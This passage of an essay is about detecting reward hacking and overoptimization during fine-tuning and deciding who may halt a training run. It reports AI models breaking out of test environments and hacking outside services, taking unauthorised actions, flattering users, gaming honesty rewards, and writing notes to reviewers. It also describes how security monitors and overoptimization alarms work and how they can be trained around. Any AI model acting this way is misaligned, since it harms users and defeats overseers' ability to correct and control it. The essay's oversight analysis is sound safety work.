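A higher limit has to be based on experience of where true performance peaks, which varies with the size of the reward model and how the training method uses up divergence. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers produces a divergence of only 5.9. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize.

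Some changes raise the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can matter a great deal. Suppose that, on 1% of prompts, a model goes from giving a dangerous answer one time in a thousand to giving it every time. The average divergence rises by only 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07.

The safe amount of divergence may also differ between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion model showed severe overoptimization at amounts of divergence that did little harm to the other two. They ran each setting only once, so this may be partly chance, and Gao's two model sizes peaked at almost the same divergence. Still, a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that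 severe overoptimization routinely occurs even under strict KL limits. Crossing a limit is therefore a reason to examine the model, but checks are still needed when divergence stays below it.

### Stopping before true reward can fall

A KL limit doesn't account for how much proxy reward the model gained for the distance it moved. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use both the gain and the distance. They prove that if the proxy is wrong by no more than a known amount, there is a point up to which training can't reduce true reward.

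They describe a model's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat sides. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so every reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. They measure the proxy's error as the angle between its direction and the true reward's, and the theorem assumes that this angle is at most θ.

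With only two coordinates, the shape is a map with straight walls. Suppose the proxy reward rises fastest due north, and the true reward rises fastest in some direction within 30° of north. Training heads north until it meets a wall, then slides along the wall in whichever direction still gains proxy reward. The first wall runs 40° east of north and the next one 75° east of north. Each unit of distance then changes the rewards as follows:

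| Part of the path | Proxy reward | True reward, if it points 30° east | True reward, if it points 30° west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | +1.00 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| First wall | +0.77 | +0.98 | +0.34 |
| Second wall | +0.26 | +0.71 | −0.26 |

A step lowers a reward only if it points more than 90° away from that reward's direction. On the second wall the worst case is 75° + 30° = 105°, so true reward may fall. In general, a step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is safe if φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is cos φ times the proxy's steepest slope. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

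proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ × steepest slope of the proxy

Here sin 30° is 0.5, so training continues along the first wall (0.77) and stops at the corner before the second (0.26). The paper's corollary states the inequality in this direction, but the pseudocode reverses it.

The table also shows that stopping at the corner avoids a loss of 0.26 per unit if the true reward points west, but gives up a gain of 0.71 if it points east. Even if the proxy is exactly right, the rule gives up a gain of 0.26.

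Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they had generated both rewards and so knew the angle. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But it also stopped training when nothing would have gone wrong, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. Assuming too large an angle only makes the rule stop too soon, but assuming too small an angle can be as bad as having no rule.

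For a language model, nobody knows the angle, and the distance is measured between the frequencies of every possible answer. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments. Its cosine is roughly the correlation between the two rewards, so the correlation of 0.37 calculated earlier for GPT-5.2 and human preferences would mean an angle of about 68°. The rule would then stop the run once the proxy gain per unit of distance fell 7% below its maximum, which probably wouldn't take long.

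The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the simpler rule of stopping when a plot of proxy reward against the square root of KL divergence flattens, because the theorem uses a different distance. That rule would also have failed in Gao's experiments, where the proxy score kept rising roughly linearly on that scale while the gold score fell.

### Reading the training log

Wang and colleagues, who planted bonuses for features such as self-praise, tested detectors on the hard case. Because they knew which feature they had planted, they could tell when the exploitation began in each run. They gave an AI agent the training log, which contained the prompts, answers, proxy scores and scoring rubrics, but not the score without the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut the model might be exploiting, counted how often it appeared, and searched for the step where it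 took hold.

The agent found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. The largest error was 82 steps, in a run where the shortcut spread gradually. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six runs, and giving one of them the proxy scores didn't help. A single answer that praises itself can look good, so the problem shows up only when the same praise appears in most of the high-scoring answers and in few of the early ones.

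This is the most promising evidence for any of the automatic signals, but it measures how well the agent can tell in hindsight when exploitation began. An agent reading a live log would have no answers from later in the run to compare against, so it would take some time to notice the change. All six runs contained exploitation, so they can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a healthy run. The shortcuts were also planted, and ones that arise during ordinary training may be harder to identify.

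The early log may also help a team decide when to schedule its checks. Over the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues measured whether each planted feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Exploitation began as early as step 68 when the feature was about equally common in both, but at step 478 when its odds in good answers were about half those in bad ones. Deng and colleagues predict when hacking will start before the run begins. They used their predictions to choose safer training material and to find the prompts that contributed most to hacking, and these changes delayed hacking in later runs. Given their average error of 24%, a team that expects trouble at step 400 should schedule a human check by about step 300.

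Once someone has identified a suspicious habit, testing it takes little effort. The survey describes "evaluator stress tests", which make controlled changes to the model's answers during training. A team could, for example, delete the apologies from 200 answers and score them again. If the scores drop sharply, the reward model scores answers higher for apologizing.

### Too little change, or too much

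Other detectors compare the model's recent text with its earlier text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, look for text that has stopped changing. They studied models that write their own questions, answer them and train on the results, in rounds. After each round they fit a small language model to that round's text, then calculate

learnable information gain = average surprise at the new round's text − average surprise at the previous round's text

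Surprise is the negative log probability per token under the small model. If the small model fits perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy (a measure of how varied the text is). A gain near zero means the new round contains little that the old one didn't. The alarm goes off when the gain falls below 10% of its first-round value, and training stops if the gain stays below that level for two rounds in a row.

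They ran six training methods for 15 rounds each, on a 4-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the alarm came one to four rounds before the peak. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy peaked at round 4 and then dropped from 43% to 29%, while reward variance, entropy and two measures of diversity gave no clear warning. (In Çağatan and Akgün's runs, by contrast, entropy rose with overoptimization, so its meaning seems to depend on the set-up.)

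| Checkpoint kept | Average accuracy, six methods |
|---|---|
| Last round | 39.0% |
| Stopped by information gain | 46.3% |
| Stopped when held-out accuracy stalled for two rounds | 47.0% |
| Best possible | 47.2% |

The measure adds only about 2% to the compute used in a round and needs no answer key, but its alarm can come too late if the training task changes. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, the alarm from a small model still fitted to the mathematics came two rounds after the peak. Refitting the small model on the first round of programming moved the alarm to one round before the peak. A team that changes its training prompts partway through would also have to refit the small model.

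A more serious problem is that the alarm could miss other kinds of decline. These models declined because they were repeating themselves, and none of the runs used a learned reward model. A model that is learning to apologise more, or to pile up legal citations, writes text that keeps changing, so the gain could stay high while true performance falls. The alarm would also go off in a healthy run that has learned all it can, so a low gain is better evidence that further training won't help than that it is doing harm. Since all six runs declined, the experiment can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

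An older approach looks for answers that have become unusual. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model that compresses each answer into a representation, keeping mainly what predicts human preferences. When a language model overoptimized, many of its answers landed far from the starting model's in this representation, and an index of this separation served as the warning. Its successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), measures the share of answers that are outliers, meaning they land at a distance that fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers should reach. In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 10 outliers would be normal and 25 would be suspicious.

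Miao's team found the pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, but used GPT-4 rather than human judges to decide which answers were hacked. The method also works only with this type of reward model. The 2025 version adds a training penalty on the same distance that the warning uses. A team that adopts both is training the model to avoid triggering the warning, so the team should keep at least one monitoring signal out of the reward.

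Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, ask how soon a monitor could tell that a model has changed at all. The monitor reads answers one by one and runs a sequential test of whether they come from the original model, with a false alarm rate of α. For small α, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / KL

answers. An opponent who wants to collect as much reward as possible before detection should therefore maximise reward per unit of KL divergence. Harris and colleagues prove that this leads to the usual training objective, reward minus a KL penalty, with one particular penalty strength. The penalty is then the price of becoming easier to detect.

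In the experiment, the opponent trained a model to write longer stories, and the monitor trained its own copy to identify what to look for. With α at 5%, the monitor detected the change in an 8-billion-parameter model after 1.08 stories on average and in a 1-billion-parameter model after 4 to 7. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 6%.

A handful of answers is enough to show that a model has changed, but that is of little use for halting a run, because training is supposed to change the model. Showing that the model has become worse takes much more data. The same formula gives the 600 human comparisons that the betting process needed to detect a fall to a 45% win rate, because the KL divergence between a 45% coin and a fair one is only 0.005. The test for change could be useful on prompts far from the training task, where a team expects no change and would want to know about one.

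The penalty strength itself may be more useful. As the 8-billion-parameter model's stories got longer, an AI judge rated their narrative more coherent at first and then less so, which is a small case of overoptimization. The method chose models near the point where the ratings began to fall. But because it trains a new model for each penalty it tries, it can help set up a run and can't warn about one in progress.

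### From a warning to a decision

None of these signals has a measured false alarm rate on ordinary fine-tuning runs, so none should end a run by itself. The thresholds in the plan proposed below need testing on the logs of earlier runs, including healthy ones.

| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| Most answers hit the length limit, or KL divergence doubles within five steps | Pause automatically |
| KL divergence passes the lowest level at which an earlier, similar run declined | Extra human check |
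| A log-reading agent names a habit that is spreading among high-scoring answers | Extra human check |
| The share of outlier answers is well above normal in two batches in a row | Extra human check |
| Information gain stays near zero for two rounds | Review for futility |

An automatic pause suits a collapse because an engineer can confirm the collapse by reading 20 answers, so the hardware sits idle for only minutes. The subtler signals need a full human check. Training should normally continue until the results arrive, as with the planned checks, but if the model acts on live systems, the team should disconnect it at the first warning.

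A warning doesn't have to be very reliable to justify an extra check. An extra check halfway between two planned ones finds a decline five hours sooner and saves $50,000 of training. Each check costs $5,000, so the extra one is worthwhile if the chance of a decline is above 10%, or above about 16% if the check catches only 64% of declines. Without any warning, the chance at that point is about 5%, so the warning only has to be two to four times as likely after a decline as in healthy training.

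The team should set aside part of the false alarm rate for these extra checks. In the example run, the five planned checks could have 0.8% each, leaving 1% for up to four extra checks at 0.25% each. As long as each extra check uses new prompts, the total false alarm rate is still at most 5%, even though warnings determine when the extra checks happen.

This reduces power somewhat. The planned checks would catch a fall to a 45% win rate 77% of the time instead of 80%, and the extra checks would catch it 64% of the time. Using 1,500 comparisons for an extra check instead of 1,000 raises its power to 86%. A team that uses the CUSUM has to recalculate its threshold, because four more checks at the old threshold would raise the false alarm rate from 4.7% to about 9%.

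The prompts for an extra check must be a random sample, like those for any other check. If evaluators judge only the answers that the detector flagged, they will see the strangest ones, and a healthy checkpoint could easily lose. They can read the flagged answers afterwards to find out what went wrong.

The extra checks should perhaps be easier to fail, because a good warning is evidence of a real decline. A fixed error budget counts it only as another chance for error. If 30% of past warnings followed a real decline, then under the mid-run costs from the section on boundaries, the rule with the lowest expected cost halts the run below a win rate of 47.4%, compared with 45.6% under the error budget above. The 47.4% rule halts a healthy run after about 5% of false warnings. A team should probably use this rule if it has a record of how often its warnings have been right, but should keep to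 the budget if its detector is new and has no such record.

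## Who sees the results and who can stop the run

Someone has to halt the run when it crosses a boundary, and the people closest to it may have reasons to wait. Suppose the head of the training team has promised to finish the example run by Friday. With the costs used earlier, $50,000 for a needless halt and $500,000 for a missed decline, the company should halt once the probability of a decline passes about 9%. To the team's head, a needless halt may feel four times as bad because it breaks the promise. A missed decline may feel only a tenth as bad, because another team will probably find it later. The same formula then gives the head a threshold of 200/(200 + 50), or 80%.

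The company and the team head can both read the evidence honestly and still reach different decisions, because they use different thresholds. If one check in ten finds a decline, the company's threshold halts the run below a win rate of 47.6%, which catches 95% of falls to 45%. The team head's threshold halts it below 45.7%, which catches only 67% of them.

### Data monitoring committees

In medicine, a *data monitoring committee* reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Its members are experts who are independent of the trial and have no stake in the results. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), traces the idea to a 1967 report by advisers to the National Institutes of Health. The advisers thought that someone had to watch the results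 to keep patients safe, but that the people who designed and ran a trial couldn't be fully objective about them.

The guideline was still a draft, and not in effect, at the end of July 2026, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) by Advarra, a company that runs data monitoring committees. Once FDA finalises it, it will replace the 2006 version. Neither version is binding, and US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

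The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) usually helps choose the committee's members. Most are doctors in the relevant specialty or experts in running trials, and at least one is a statistician. For an unusually risky trial, FDA suggests considering an ethicist as well. The sponsor may pay members for their committee work, but they should have no other current financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. People known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable.

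These rules can exclude the people who know most, because leading researchers have often worked with someone involved in the trial. FDA therefore lets the sponsor's staff and the investigators speak to the committee, but limits what they see and which sessions they attend. An AI company would probably find it harder to recruit members, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for the company itself or for a competitor.

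Every committee should work under a written charter, which the members accept before anyone analyses interim data and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter lists the questions the committee will answer, the recommendations it can make, the meeting schedule, the data it will see and the number of members needed for a decision. In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) also ask that trial protocols state who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision to stop. If a trial has no committee, its protocol should explain why.

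Only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see how the treatments compare. The FDA counts results as unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B, so by this standard the CAST board was unblinded from its first look at Drug X and Drug Y. Meetings often begin with an open session, where the sponsor and investigators can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. They then leave, and the committee discusses the comparison in a closed session with separate minutes. Its report to the sponsor may be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed.

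The committee can recommend stopping the trial, changing it, or suspending it until some uncertainty is resolved, but the sponsor decides. A committee that recommends a change should give the sponsor only the data needed to judge the recommendation, because the sponsor may reject it and continue the trial. FDA also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation to the agency, so a sponsor that complies can't overrule its committee without FDA knowing about the recommendation. An AI company could ignore a similar recommendation about a training run without anyone outside the company knowing.

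### A chain of authority in one trial

In *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, Machin, Whittley and colleagues (2024) set out such a chain for THRIVE, a British trial. They planned to enrol 6,660 people having treatment for varicose veins and test whether blood-thinning drugs prevent dangerous clots. Patients and doctors know who receives the drugs, but the people who scan for clots do not.

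The trial has one formal interim analysis, which takes place when half of the main results are in:

1. The monitoring committee approves the stopping boundaries before it sees any unblinded data.
2. A statistician with no other role in the trial analyses the results.
3. If the results cross a boundary, the committee may recommend stopping.
4. An independent steering committee accepts or rejects the recommendation.

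The process for harm is looser, and the protocol sets no statistical criterion for it. The monitoring committee can decide at any time that the drugs are causing avoidable harm, and the steering committee then endorses that decision.

A fine-tuning team could divide the work in a similar way. The table is a proposal by analogy:

| In a trial | In a fine-tuning run | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessors | Evaluators | Pairs of answers, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which |
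| Independent statistician | Analyst outside the training team | Every judgment, matched to its checkpoint |
| Monitoring committee | Monitor | The analyst's results and the training log |
| Steering committee or sponsor | Executive who can approve a restart | The monitor's advice and the figures behind it |
| Investigators | Training team | The training log and the decision |

The THRIVE protocol also suggests letting the monitor enforce the harm boundary and halt a run that looks wrong even if it has crossed no boundary. The second power guards against faults that nobody thought to measure.

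### Runs too short for a committee

CAST's board met in September 1988 and again in April 1989. The example run lasts only 50 hours, so it would end before most committees could schedule a meeting.

Some trials have the same difficulty. FDA warns that convening a committee may be impractical and of little value when a trial enrols patients quickly and follows them only briefly. If independent oversight is still critical, it suggests planned pauses, for example before each increase in dose, or one or more independent monitors who can review the data quickly.

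Independent monitors suit a short training run. The example run is checked every 10 hours and results arrive a day later, so its five decisions fall between hours 34 and 74. Some will come at night, so two or three people should share the job, using the same written rules. The last three results arrive after training has finished, when the monitor can only decide whether the team may keep the checkpoint. A faster evaluation would therefore give the monitor more power to stop the run than a larger committee would.

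Planned pauses are more expensive. Leaving the hardware idle for a day while waiting for results costs $240,000, so pausing at all five checks would cost $1.2 million, more than twice the $500,000 price of the training itself. A team should save pauses for steps comparable to raising the dose in a drug trial, which might include giving the model internet access or letting it learn from live users. One pause before such a step may be worth $240,000.

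FDA also notes that some reactions are so distinctive that a single case can show the drug caused them, and the sponsor's own safety staff may be able to identify those without a committee. Similarly, whoever is on duty should have the authority to pause a run after one confirmed catastrophic answer.

### What the training team should see

In a clinical trial, investigators who know which treatment is ahead may treat or recruit patients differently, which biases the final result. The argument for hiding interim results is weaker in fine-tuning. If each check is analyzed separately and uses new prompts, an engineer can change the learning rate after seeing a bad score without raising the false alarm rate of the next check, and the change may fix the problem.

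The analyst should still release nothing until the batch is complete, because a training team that can watch judgments arrive may start arguing for or against a halt after the first 300. Individual judgments are more sensitive because engineers who study them can adjust the reward to suit the evaluators' tastes, which would make the human check another proxy.

Engineers who see none of the results can't repair the run. A reasonable compromise is to tell them the win rate after the monitor has made a decision, and to show them examples of bad answers to prompts that the checks never use. The monitor should see the reward and the rest of the training log, because a sudden change in either may explain a bad result.

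### The GPT-4o release

The flattering version of GPT-4o shows what can happen when expert reviewers are allowed to object but nobody has agreed in advance how much an objection counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case.

In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to the model behind ChatGPT that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

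Before release, the model went through automatic tests, hands-on testing by experts, and an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured flattery, and none of the experts explicitly named it as the problem, though people at OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

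OpenAI then went with the favourable numbers over a vague objection and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

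The user test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. The model had been trained to win approval, so higher approval was little evidence that it had improved. The experts' unease was vaguer, but it didn't depend on user ratings.

This decision was about releasing a finished model rather than halting a training run, but it raises the same question of authority, and OpenAI changed its answer. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

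A veto based on a feeling could block many good models, so it might be better for an objection to trigger a further test. In this case, OpenAI could have shown evaluators 1,000 random pairs of answers from the old and new models and asked which answer flattered the user more. At the earlier prices for general raters, this test would have cost about $5,000 and taken roughly a day. Someone would still have had to turn "slightly off" into a question that evaluators could answer.

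### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a much stricter security rule in August 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyberattack abilities.

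OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured and tested its research systems. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

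OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
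5. Unless those teams can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at or above the level of Sol, another OpenAI model, use tools. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls the pause automatic, but OpenAI describes a pause that people still have to carry out. The rule requires staff to justify continuing rather than stopping.

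OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the model uses to write the answers being monitored. If writing answers took half the example run's budget, monitoring would cost $1,000 an hour, or $50,000 for the run, twice the price of the five human checks.

The two-week pause and the 30-minute rule both concerned security and unauthorised actions, not declining quality. An investigator can often tell within 30 minutes whether a model has broken into another computer, but the same limit would not work for a human check of quality because nobody can collect 1,000 careful comparisons that quickly.

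A team could still adopt the reversed burden of proof with a longer deadline. After a first result worse than −1.55, evaluators judge a second batch while training continues. If they haven't finished that batch within, say, 12 hours, the run pauses until they do. Without a deadline, a training team that wants to avoid a halt has no reason to hurry the evaluation.

As with the planned checks, pausing makes financial sense only if other jobs can use the hardware. But because about 63% of such first results should reflect a real decline, those jobs have to recover only about 37% of the hardware's normal value, instead of 90%. Pausing is much easier to justify for a company that keeps a queue of smaller jobs ready.

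### Promises to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop, which should make it harder to give in to pressure later. Anthropic's experience shows how difficult such a promise is to keep. The first version of its safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This applied to catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

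Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main argument is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

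In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Anthropic also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone.

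Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promised to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It has since published three more versions, and the latest took effect on 26 May 2026.

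Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Participants in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. One quoted a piece about commitments of this type, under which a developer delays its work "if needed". The participant conceded that the piece didn't explicitly mention a developer pausing on its own, but thought it would be strange to read it as applying only when competitors also delayed.

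Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force for a pause that could last months, but very little for a halting rule like this, because a false alarm delays one run by a day or so and a correct alarm saves computation. The problem of ambiguous thresholds only partly applies. Anyone can verify that 455 wins is below a limit of 463, but people can still argue about whether the evaluators were measuring the right thing, and a team under pressure probably will.

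Even after giving up the promise, Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan reports. The halt followed two incidents disclosed in late July 2026, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

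The criticism fits some of these decisions better than others. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing safety framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. But no published rule seems to have set the length of OpenAI's two-week training pause or of Anthropic's pause. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's pause, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that market pressure may determine how long such efforts last. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars.

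### Four ways to assign the authority

A company can let the training team decide when to stop a run, give a separate internal team the power to pause it, take advice from an outside body, or make the pause automatic and require approval to restart. No published study appears to have compared these arrangements on real runs, so the ratings below are based on judgment.

| Arrangement | Time to act | Knowledge of the run | Risk of leaks | Resistance to commercial pressure |
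|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team decides | Minutes | Best | Lowest | Weakest |
| Separate internal team can pause | Minutes to hours | Good | Low | Moderate |
| Outside body advises | Days to weeks | Limited | Highest | Strong, if it can publish |
| Automatic pause, approval to restart | Seconds once results arrive | None needed to pause | Low | Strong at the pause, weaker at the restart |

The argument for the training team is that its engineers know the run well enough to tell a real decline from a broken evaluation script, and they can act without explaining the system to anyone. A separate monitor would add little to a cheap experiment whose results nobody is waiting for, such as Ye and Benton's. On an expensive run with a deadline, the 80% threshold from the start of this section becomes a serious risk.

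A separate internal team has almost as much access as the training team and no personal deadline, and the company keeps its secrets in-house. But the team's members still depend on the company for their pay, and often own its shares. One Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves development decisions based on the company's risk assessments, but shares the final say with the chief executive. Staff can report breaches of the company's scaling policy anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member. A monitoring team needs similar protection, and its head should not report to the head of training.

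Such a team can also lose the people it depends on. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people in safety and ethics had recently left. A written rule with named deputies is less vulnerable to departures than an informal understanding that people will listen to a respected colleague.

An outside body has the most freedom to deliver bad news, but it is slow and needs access to confidential information. Anthropic plans to ask external reviewers of its risk reports for public comments within 30 days, about 14 times the length of the example run. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic can stop them from revealing confidential details but not from publishing criticism. Anthropic requires this review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. It also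 says no well-established organisations exist for this work.

These limits suggest using outsiders before and after a run. Beforehand, they can approve the boundary, the reference checkpoint and the list of people with authority, much as THRIVE's committee approves its boundaries before seeing data. Afterward, they can read the record of halts and overrides. This need not delay a run if the company uses the same plan for many runs.

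With an automatic pause, nobody has to volunteer to stop a colleague's work. Nolan describes a version Anthropic uses for security, which blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. For declining quality, the training software could stop the run as soon as the analyst enters a result beyond the harm boundary.

False alarms cost little on average if the boundary is strict. If a restart takes a day to approve, each false alarm in the example run costs $240,000 in idle hardware. At a 5% false alarm rate, that averages $12,000 per healthy run, or about 2% of the training cost. If the boundary were loose enough to stop a quarter of healthy runs, the average would be $60,000, and the team should require a second batch of comparisons before pausing.

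Even when halting is automatic, people under commercial pressure can keep a run going in two ways. They can set the boundary so low that the run never crosses it, so an outsider should see the boundary before the run starts. They can also approve every restart, so the approver should be someone who gains nothing from finishing on time, and should give reasons in writing.

The best arrangement for an expensive run probably combines an automatic pause when results reach the stopping boundary, an internal monitor who can also stop the run on their own judgment, an executive outside the training team who approves restarts, and an external body that reviews the plan and the overrides. For a small run, one colleague from another team with a copy of the stopping rule may be enough.

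The record of overrides can reveal a problem. If about 63% of pauses should reflect real declines, ten pauses should include six or seven real declines. The chance that at least nine of the ten are false alarms is only about one in a thousand. An executive who restarts nine of ten paused runs without changing anything is therefore either giving in to pressure or working with a boundary based on a badly wrong estimate of the risk.

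## What to do after a halt

A halt stops the damage, but the team still has a model it can't release. It now has six things to do:

1. Confirm the decline with fresh comparisons.
2. Choose a checkpoint to return to.
3. Find the cause.
4. Repair it.
5. Meet the conditions for restarting.
6. Record the decision.

The most detailed public account of a developer rolling back a training run is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). In February, during reinforcement learning for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some training tasks did mention a reviewer, but the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the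 model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks. Anthropic mentions no preset boundary, so the decision seems to have been a judgment call.

### Measuring the decline again

A result bad enough to halt a run tends to exaggerate the decline, because bad luck helps a result cross the boundary. The example run halts at 463 wins or fewer out of 1,000. If the true win rate is p and the standard error is SE, the average win rate among halted checks is

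p − SE × φ(x) / Φ(x), where x = (46.3% − p) / SE

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left.

| True win rate | Chance of a halt | Average win rate when halted | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 45.8% | 4.2 points |
| 48% | 14% | 45.5% | 2.5 points |
| 45% | 80% | 44.4% | 0.6 points |
| 40% | over 99% | 40.0% | none |

The first three rows look almost the same to the team, although one model is healthy and another has lost five points. To tell which case it is in, the team should collect 1,000 comparisons on new prompts and use only those to estimate the decline. Averaging them with the first batch would keep half of that batch's exaggeration of the decline. If the plan already required two bad batches before a halt, both exaggerate the decline, and the team needs a third batch for its estimate.

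The team should also rule out a broken evaluation, as CAST's board did when it looked for mislabelled pills. One test is to have evaluators compare two sets of answers from the reference checkpoint. Each set should win about half the time.

### The dispute over trials that stopped early

Doctors have argued about the same exaggeration in trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that did not stop early for benefit. On average, the relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. A treatment that reduced risk by 20% in the other trials would therefore seem to reduce it by 43% in the stopped trials. The gap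 was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap once the analysis accounted for the number of events.

Several statisticians objected. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that the comparison sorts trials by their results, which guarantees a gap. In another letter, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that estimates from trials with stopping rules are nearly right on average, and that implausibly large results should be shrunk towards the results of other studies. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that a stopped trial tends to overestimate the benefit, but said that statisticians can correct the overestimate and that it is a poor reason to keep patients on a worse treatment. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when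 the comparison group included the stopped trials.

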